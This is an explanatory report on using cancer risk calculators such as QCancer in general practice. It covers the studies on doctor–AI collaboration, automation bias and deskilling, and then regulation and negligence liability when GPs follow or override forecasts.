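| | Six-month survival, slow tumours | Six-month survival, fast tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours have it | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Out of every 100 patients with fast tumours, 20 more now die within six months. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that everything was going well, because the model predicted that these patients would do badly and their worse outcomes make it appear to have improved.

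Checking calibration would reveal a problem in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% now survive. But poor calibration can also be a sign of success. Suppose QRISK gives a group of people a 20% risk of cardiovascular disease, their GPs prescribe statins, and only 15% of them develop it. The forecast now looks too high because it helped to prevent the disease. If developers then lowered the forecast to 15% to match, GPs might stop offering statins to similar people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes, because the same forecast can be right both times only if the outcomes are the same.

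The mathematics covers a simplified case in which a model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and doctors had previously treated either everybody or nobody. In general practice, people forecast to be at high risk usually get more care, so the radiotherapy example is not typical. If the treatment helps everyone who gets it, the AUC should fall once GPs start using the model. If nobody used to get the treatment, the AUC falls because high-risk patients are now doing better, but if everybody did, it falls because low-risk patients have lost a treatment that helped them. The second case matters for models meant to reduce the number of tests, such as the one in *COLOFIT* for people with bowel symptoms.

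Some forecasts for GPs could also be self-fulfilling. If PRISM made GPs more willing to admit the patients on its lists, as Snooks and colleagues suggest, more of those patients would go into hospital and PRISM would seem more accurate. A cancer forecast can affect whether anyone finds a tumour, though not whether the patient already has one. If a GP sees a low figure and decides not to test the man with loose bowels, and his cancer stays hidden for more than two years, a study with a two-year limit like Hippisley-Cox and Coupland's would count him as cancer-free and the low forecast as correct.

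## How should the work be divided between doctor and model?

Doctors with AI help usually do better than doctors alone. But when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone. How a practice combines a GP's judgement with a forecast may therefore matter as much as how good each of them is.

### When a combination does worse than one of its parts

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people with the AI's help. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. If the standard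 deviation were 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and about 2 points lower than the better of the two.

When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. With fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. A person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it.

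The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the reason. The analysis left out simple predictive models, so it does not cover calculators like QCancer.

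Several medical trials show the same gap. Each row of the table uses its own scoring system, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial reviewed by Sánchez | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Complex lung cancer | 53 points | 66 points | about 85 points |

The kidney figures, from *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, measure how often the right diagnosis was among the first three. The lung cancer figures come from *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 250 doctors wrote treatment plans that were scored against requirements drawn up by a panel of specialists. All three studies used written cases, which gave the AI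 every fact it needed. The gap is also not universal. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which pooled studies of clinicians working with language models, found only that the combination did not always beat the AI alone.

It is unclear whether a GP using QCancer is more like the people identifying birds or the people judging hotel reviews. The vignette studies suggest that GPs are poor at weighing symptoms, but real GPs also have information that the calculator lacks. QCancer cannot work alone, because someone has to ask the patient about symptoms. For a GP deciding whether to open it, comparing assisted with unaided judgement is therefore more useful than comparing assisted judgement with QCancer alone.

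### Doctor first or forecast first

An eRAT prompt appears when the GP opens the record, which may be before the patient has said anything. With QCancer, the GP can take the history and form a view first. The order could matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they answered, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and comment on each diagnosis. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, completed 254 written cases in hour-long sessions. In randomly chosen sessions, doctors saw the AI's analysis first. In the others, they answered using ordinary reference sources, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

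Doctors who saw the AI's answers before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance (3.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (1.1 to 16).

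That is a weak argument for showing a forecast first, because the AI was usually right and any arrangement that made doctors follow it more closely would have raised their scores. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with faulty advice to find out which order better protects patients from it.

When doctors went first, they pasted their own answers into the chat with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of doctor-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases, although the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's view. QCancer has no field for the GP's opinion, so it cannot be influenced by it. A GP who uses a chatbot can avoid the problem by entering only the facts of the case.

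Doctors who give their own answer before consulting a model are still willing to change it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, who was either a white man or a Black woman. After answering each of four questions, the doctors consulted GPT-4 and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% with the male patient and from 63% to 80% with the female patient. However, the study used only one case. It also had no group that reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

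AI advice given halfway through a consultation can also help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations with AI suggestions and 62.3% without, after adjustment.

Amar Rughani, a retired GP in Sheffield, favours judging first for a different reason. He believes GPs keep their judgement strong by struggling with problems themselves. In *Ten top tips on GP-AI (a pro-human provocation)* (Rughani, 2026), he advises them to "Think first, consult AI second", and suggests they then ask the AI "What am I missing?" instead of asking for the diagnosis.

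A GP who judges the patient before seeing the forecast has something to compare it with, and what she noticed about the patient is less likely to get lost. Since neither order is clearly more accurate on average, these seem good enough reasons to prefer judging first. Doing so does not fully protect her from bad advice. The Swedish participants had all diagnosed the eardrum photographs on their own beforehand, and wrong advice still misled many of them.

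### Hiding forecasts that may be wrong

Software could also show a forecast only when the forecast is likely to be right, and otherwise leave the doctor to decide without one. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. They have usually evaluated it in simulations that assume doctors who get no forecast behave as they would if the software did not exist.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states and gave each nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided whether to give the treatment for each condition.

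All 259 clinicians worked through three cases without AI, then six with an AI score for each condition. Three of the six included at least one score that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. A randomly chosen 125 of the clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the software hid the potentially harmful scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

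| Decisions about conditions with a potentially harmful score | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment withheld when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians missed needed treatment about as often as when they saw the wrong scores, and significantly more often than without AI. Clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that a hidden score did not mean the patient was free of the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have assumed so anyway, or may have focused on the conditions that still had a score.

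Real software would probably do worse, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones for realism. A working system has to estimate which of its forecasts are wrong. Training may help. Missed treatment rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 points among the rest. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be doctors, so their experience may not explain the difference.

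The experiment is directly relevant to eRATs because GPs could also take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the risk is low. If the software cannot give a reliable forecast because the record is incomplete, it should display the reason, such as "no recent weight recorded". The GP could then weigh the patient.

### Interrupting only when doctor and forecast disagree

Software could instead run in the background and alert the GP only if her decision conflicts with the forecast. She would not see the forecast before deciding, so it could not anchor her judgement, and most consultations would go uninterrupted.

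The vignette study of bowel cancer gives a rough idea of the possible gain. GPs referred 74% of the patients above the threshold. If the software had flagged the decisions not to refer the other 26%, and GPs had changed half of them, they would have referred 87%. The software could also flag referrals of patients below the threshold, but GPs referred 46% of those patients, so the interruptions would be frequent. GPs also respond less to low forecasts than to high ones. It would make more sense for the software to interrupt only when a GP plans no test or referral for a patient at high risk.

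Nobody seems to have tested such a check with a cancer forecast in general practice. The nearest example is AI Consult, the Kenyan tool whose red warnings interrupt clinical officers as they write their notes. According to the University of Birmingham, the trial showed that clinics could use it without undermining patients' trust. Most of its warnings were sound, but officers seldom followed them fully. A check running in the background could also make GPs less careful if they expect it to catch their mistakes.

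### Letting software decide some cases

Some researchers think a doctor should not be involved in every decision. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon perform five basic cognitive tasks in medicine better than doctors, including doctors who use AI. They called this prospect "unsettling" but probable, according to the medical reference service epocrates. They expect AI to work autonomously in some parts of care by 2030, although health systems have no way of paying for care without a clinician and medical schools still train students for those tasks. The best evidence for their view is the gap between AI alone and doctors assisted by it. If doctors make a good system's answers worse, their review may harm patients.

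Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, proposes a more limited division. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports his talk on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI separated abnormal from normal findings better than 78% of them, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was confident, and it did harm when the prediction was uncertain. Rajpurkar would let AI read the cases where its predictions are confident and leave the rest to doctors, who would see its output only when they were unsure.

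Screening offers some support for automating part of the work. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with standard reading). A radiologist still made the final decision, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Sánchez also describes a fully autonomous system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it identified 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

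Those systems work from an image that contains most of what they need, whereas a cancer forecast in general practice depends on what patients mention and GPs record. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review, describes a trial of software that searched patients' records for signs of dementia. The software alone did not increase new diagnoses (10.3%, against 12.4% without it). When patients also answered a questionnaire, the figure rose to 15.4%.

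Rughani objects more broadly. He would let AI handle work that follows rules, such as coding, referral letters and routine reviews of long-term conditions. But he thinks AI may be "the wrong tool altogether" for problems that depend on a relationship, as when a patient hides what is really wrong or has suffering that no diagnosis explains. He thinks GPs' expertise begins with these problems.

He and the supporters of automation might agree about much of a GP's day, but they would disagree about how many cases are as simple as they look. NICE recommends a stool test for patients like the man with loose bowels, so software could offer him one without a GP, and a mistake would do little harm. If the test is negative and he keeps losing weight, the recommendation no longer determines what to do next.

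Letting software decide that a patient needs nothing would be much riskier. In the English test of QCancer, about 22% of cancers in men and 34% in women were in people below the 3% threshold. Many of them may have had no recorded symptoms, so a GP might not have referred them either. But if software closed every case below 3%, nobody would have the chance to notice that one of these patients looked ill. A lower cut-off would miss fewer cancers but leave more cases for GPs to decide.

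### Do doctors lose skill?

Any arrangement that spares doctors some of the work might leave them less able to do it unaided. The main evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study of 19 Polish bowel specialists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Their four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the day. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

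The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. Doctors who are used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less actively without it.

Other explanations are possible because the study compared two periods and had no centres without AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. The same doctors seem to have been much busier, so hurry or tiredness could explain some of the decline. The published counts include 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, even though the researchers left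 out the first 100 at each centre. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

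| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the change in odds ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

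Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors go back to working alone. They also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

A GP who relies on a cancer calculator may not lose much skill at estimating risk, because her unaided estimates may not be very accurate to begin with. Her questioning of patients could suffer more. If an eRAT usually flags suspicious combinations of symptoms, she may stop looking for those combinations herself. The eRAT could then miss patients, because it depends on the symptoms she records.

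### Forecasts as training

The same forecasts might instead teach GPs something, but doctors do not necessarily learn from using AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but almost none of that gain remained after the AI was removed, once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. This may be because the marker appeared while the doctors were still looking, so they saw the answer without learning what they would have missed.

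A GP who writes down an estimate before opening QCancer sees how far off she was. English GPs' estimates improved slightly this way, but whether such gains last is unknown. To find out, researchers could train half of a group of GPs this way, test everyone without forecasts six months later, and compare their estimates with real patients' outcomes.

### One practice and one cancer calculator

The best-supported arrangement for a GP practice is to let the GP judge first, then show the forecast, and use it mainly to question decisions not to investigate. No trial has tested the whole sequence, but a practice with access to QCancer could adopt it without new software:

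1. The GPs agree when to use the calculator, for instance whenever an adult has a symptom that could indicate cancer and the guideline does not already settle what to do. They also agree on the risk at which they will reconsider a decision not to investigate, such as NICE's 3%.
2. During the appointment, the GP asks about every symptom on QCancer's form and records the answers, including symptoms the patient does not have. She weighs the man with loose bowels if nobody has done so recently.
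3. Before looking at the forecast, she writes down her own estimate of his risk and her plan. She might put "about 2%, see again in a month".
4. She opens QCancer, checks that the entries are correct, and reads the figure of 4.65%.
5. Because the figure is above the agreed level and her plan includes no test, she reconsiders. She either offers him the stool test now or records a reason not to, such as last month's clear colonoscopy.
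6. If she had planned a test and the figure came out at 1.8%, she would go ahead with the test. A low forecast may reflect something missing from the record, so she would not cancel on that basis alone.
7. Every three months, the GPs review patients for whom the plan and the forecast disagreed, including those they did not refer, and look up who turned out to have cancer. Five GPs would see only 35 to 40 new cancers a year between them, too few to check QCancer's calibration. They could still find symptoms that nobody had recorded and patients who never came back.
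8. Once or twice a year, each GP estimates the risk for a set of written cases without the calculator. If the estimates drift further from the known risks, the practice has an early sign that its doctors are relying on the calculator too much.

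## Who is responsible when a doctor follows or overrides a forecast?

A practice that adopts this arrangement will record what the GP thought, what the forecast was and what she did next. The notes may help her learn, but a patient's lawyer could also read them. Suppose she wrote "about 2%, see again in a month" for the man with loose bowels, then saw the forecast of 4.65% and kept to her plan. If he turns out to have bowel cancer, she will have to explain that decision. Under British and American negligence law, she is usually responsible for her decision, whether she followed the forecast or overrode it. Some regulators apply lighter rules to software because a clinician makes the final decision.

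### When support software escapes regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Since 2016, American law has exempted decision support that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency revised in January 2026, explains how it interprets them:

- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG).
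- It uses the kind of information clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms and single test results.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by explaining in plain language what information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients their data came from. The software should also show the user which information about the patient is missing. A calculator would fall short on this point if it treated the man's unrecorded weight loss as absent and didn't flag the gap.

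The FDA's closest example to QRISK is a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against such a program. But it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, since a doctor acting urgently is unlikely to have time to check the advice. The AI tool in the EAGLE trial would also count as a device, because it analyses ECGs.

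Another example in the FDA's guidance is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases but do not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The FDA would regulate it because doctors cannot review the basis of its advice. A GP who saw only a percentage in a pop-up would similarly be unable to review the basis for it.

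The review test concerns what doctors are able to check, so software can pass even if few doctors actually check it. Software that also meets the other criteria doesn't need FDA clearance, so the agency doesn't check the accuracy of the software's forecasts before doctors use them.

### European and British rules

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

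Knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent it. In Qazi's trial, even doctors with 20 hours of AI training did worse when they received faulty advice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can warn GPs about over-reliance but cannot give them longer appointments.

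The oversight rule does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, that date applies to most medical devices that use AI. Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

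The rule may never apply to most medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a proposal to move these devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply only if the European Commission adds them. The July regulation has already moved machinery there. The European Parliament is due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

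EU data protection law gives patients a separate right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, as *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) explains. Under official guidance, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A GP who approved every forecast without looking at it would not meet that standard.

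The AI Act does not apply to British practices. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has long treated decision support as a medical device if it applies a calculation or algorithm to a patient's data for a medical purpose. Such a calculator is a medical device even if a GP makes the decision. But manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices can declare that their products meet the requirements, without approval from an outside body.

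The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, expects them to be able to justify their decisions, and using a calculator does not remove that duty. In 2022, Brigden and colleagues held a workshop with developers, clinicians, lawyers and patient representatives. Participants still worried about liability for harm from cancer risk algorithms, including who would be liable if a biased algorithm harmed patients. The researchers consider liability a longer-term problem and think it is more urgent to work out how to explain risks to patients and make access fair.

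### Four cases under negligence law

To win a negligence claim in England, a patient must show that the doctor's care fell below an acceptable standard and that this caused harm. Under the *Bolam* test, which dates from 1957, doctors generally meet the standard if they act as a responsible body of doctors would. Since the *Bolitho* case in 1997, courts have been able to reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis.

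The table applies these rules to the man with loose bowels. A forecast is "right" here if it matches the share of similar patients who have cancer.

| | Right forecast (4.65%) | Wrong forecast (1.8%, because nobody recorded his weight loss) |
|---|---|---|
| GP follows it | She offers a stool test. A claim is unlikely to succeed, even if he proves to be healthy. | She does not test him, and he has cancer. A claim may succeed if a competent GP would have asked about his weight. |
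| GP overrides it | She does not test him, and he has cancer. She needs a good reason, such as a recent clear colonoscopy. | She tests him anyway and finds the cancer. The forecast has not harmed him, so he has no claim. |

If the GP overrode the right forecast, the man would also have to show that an earlier test would probably have led to a better outcome. That may be difficult if his diagnosis was only a month late. NICE's advice to offer him a stool test would help his case at least as much as the forecast, because the advice describes what GPs should normally do.

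A GP who followed a wrong forecast would have a better defence if she could not have discovered the mistake. If a software update had wrongly halved every patient's forecast risk, for example, many responsible GPs would have relied on the new figures, so a court might well decide that she was not negligent. A patient harmed by the mistake would then have to claim against someone else.

Holm and colleagues describe a harder case from hospital care. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department uses an AI system, as the department's guideline requires. She has been told that it is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% chance that a patient with chest pain has a particular condition, so she treats him for it, but he has a different condition that makes the treatment very risky.

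By ordinary standards, the doctor is negligent if a specialist in emergency medicine would have made the right decision. Holm and colleagues object that her working conditions made the mistake more likely, because she had little time and overruling the system might have felt like overruling a senior colleague. They think doctors who rely too much on advice in such circumstances are usually not negligent, though a doctor who accepted obviously flawed advice could be.

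A GP can rely on an accurate forecast and still miss a cancer. If 1,000 patients each have a 1% risk, about ten of them have cancer. If the GP reassured all 1,000, those ten or so could complain about a late diagnosis. The law does not treat a bad outcome as proof of negligence, so each claim would depend on whether it was reasonable to reassure the patient at the time.

### How the public assigns blame

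Experiments suggest that jurors may judge doctors partly by whether they agreed with an AI system, although the two described here did not involve GPs or risk forecasts. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

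When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. The AI's recommendation seems to have mattered as well as any preference for standard treatment, because participants showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard treatment.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI system had found the abnormality than if there had been no AI. They did not clearly blame the radiologist less if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

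The participants judged short scenarios online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and in England a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury.

### Why high and low forecasts have different effects

The radiology results suggest that overriding a high forecast raises a GP's legal risk more than following a low one reduces it. If she overrides a forecast of 4.65% and the man has cancer, his lawyer can point to a warning in the record. If she follows a forecast of 1.8% and he has cancer, the lawyer can still argue that she should have asked about his weight and that 1.8% did not rule out cancer. Patients rarely sue over a test that finds nothing, so her safest legal course is to test whenever the forecast is high, and often when it is low.

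This may be one reason high figures influenced GPs more than low ones in the experiments. But Kostopoulou and colleagues found no evidence that consequences for GPs themselves affected referral, so concern for patients may matter more. However, the patients in their study were hypothetical, so the GPs faced no risk of being sued.

Keeping forecasts out of the record, as Macmillan's tool does, makes them harder to use against a GP in hindsight. It also makes it harder for a practice to find out whether its GPs had good reasons for overriding them. A short note of the reason would support the GP's decision and let colleagues learn from it.

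### Making developers share the liability

A GP may be unable to tell that a formula is faulty, but its developer can correct it for every patient. This is a good argument for making developers pay for at least some of the harm it causes. In England, a state scheme has covered negligence claims about NHS general practice since 2019, so GPs do not usually pay compensation themselves. The public may therefore end up paying for a developer's mistake.

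The EU has moved towards holding developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by defective software can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. In the UK, it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the equivalent law.

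A patient would find it hard to prove that a risk forecast was defective, because one case of cancer does not show that a 2% forecast was wrong. The patient would need evidence that far more than 2% of similar patients had cancer, which would probably require access to thousands of records. The developer could also blame missing entries in the patient's record or say that the GP made the decision.

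Greater liability might also discourage companies from offering these tools, and Usher-Smith's group recommended that manufacturers should not bear it alone. A contract could make the developer responsible for the formula and the practice responsible for the data entered. That would settle who pays in simple cases, but many mistakes will involve both the formula and the data.

### No-fault compensation

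Holm and colleagues propose compensating patients without asking who was at fault. A patient harmed after a doctor followed AI advice may not know whether to sue the doctor's employer, the developer or both, and investigating each possibility is slow and expensive. Under a no-fault scheme, the patient would not have to work this out, and doctors might be more willing to report mistakes and apologise.

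New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Injured patients cannot sue for damages, but they can claim compensation for an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment. Officials gather the evidence and make a written decision, which patients can appeal. General taxation and a levy on earnings fund the payments. In 1992, the government began requiring patients to prove medical error, but dropped this requirement in 2005. The 2005 reform made compensation easier to get and increased the scheme's cost.

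Cost is the most common reason countries don't adopt such schemes. Critics also argue that doctors and hospitals may be less careful if nobody is blamed. That concern may apply even more to developers, who could leave a faulty formula in use while the public paid for the harm. A scheme could reduce this risk by recovering money from developers whose forecasts proved badly calibrated.

Any scheme also has to decide which harms qualify, which is especially difficult with risk forecasts. In the example of the 1,000 reassured patients, compensating all ten who had cancer would mean paying for the known consequences of a reasonable threshold. Paying none of them would exclude people the scheme could be expected to help. Officials would probably still have to ask whether the GP should have tested each patient, which is close to asking whether she was at fault.

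### Oversight in a ten-minute appointment

A GP has about ten minutes to hear the man's story, examine him, agree on a plan and write notes. Even if the software comes with a full description of its data and testing, she will not have time to study it during the appointment. Time pressure may also make automation bias more likely, and Holm and colleagues write that no known measure reliably removes this bias.

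The FDA accepts this argument for urgent decisions but does not clearly extend it to decisions that are rushed but not urgent. In its examples of exempt software, the agency assumes that the professional has enough time and training to review the basis of the advice. The man's stool test can wait a day, so his case does not look time-critical, but the GP may have no more time to check the forecast than a doctor in an emergency. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

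In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) discusses the same problem in diagnosing bone marrow cancer. He suggests that doctors should explicitly confirm an AI recommendation before it enters the record, and that software should make it easy to disagree. Making disagreement easy seems sensible for GPs too, for instance by giving them a box for a one-line reason. Compulsory confirmation is less promising. Clinical officers in Kenya had to acknowledge AI Consult's red warnings, but often did not fully follow them. A click would show that the GP had seen the forecast, but not that she had checked it, and it could count against her in court.

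In less than a minute, a GP can notice that the calculator has no recent weight for a patient and weigh him. But even in an hour-long appointment, she could not discover that the formula gives a 2% risk to patients whose real risk is 4%. Developers and the NHS bodies that buy the software are in a much better position to find that error, so it makes little sense to hold the GP responsible for missing it.
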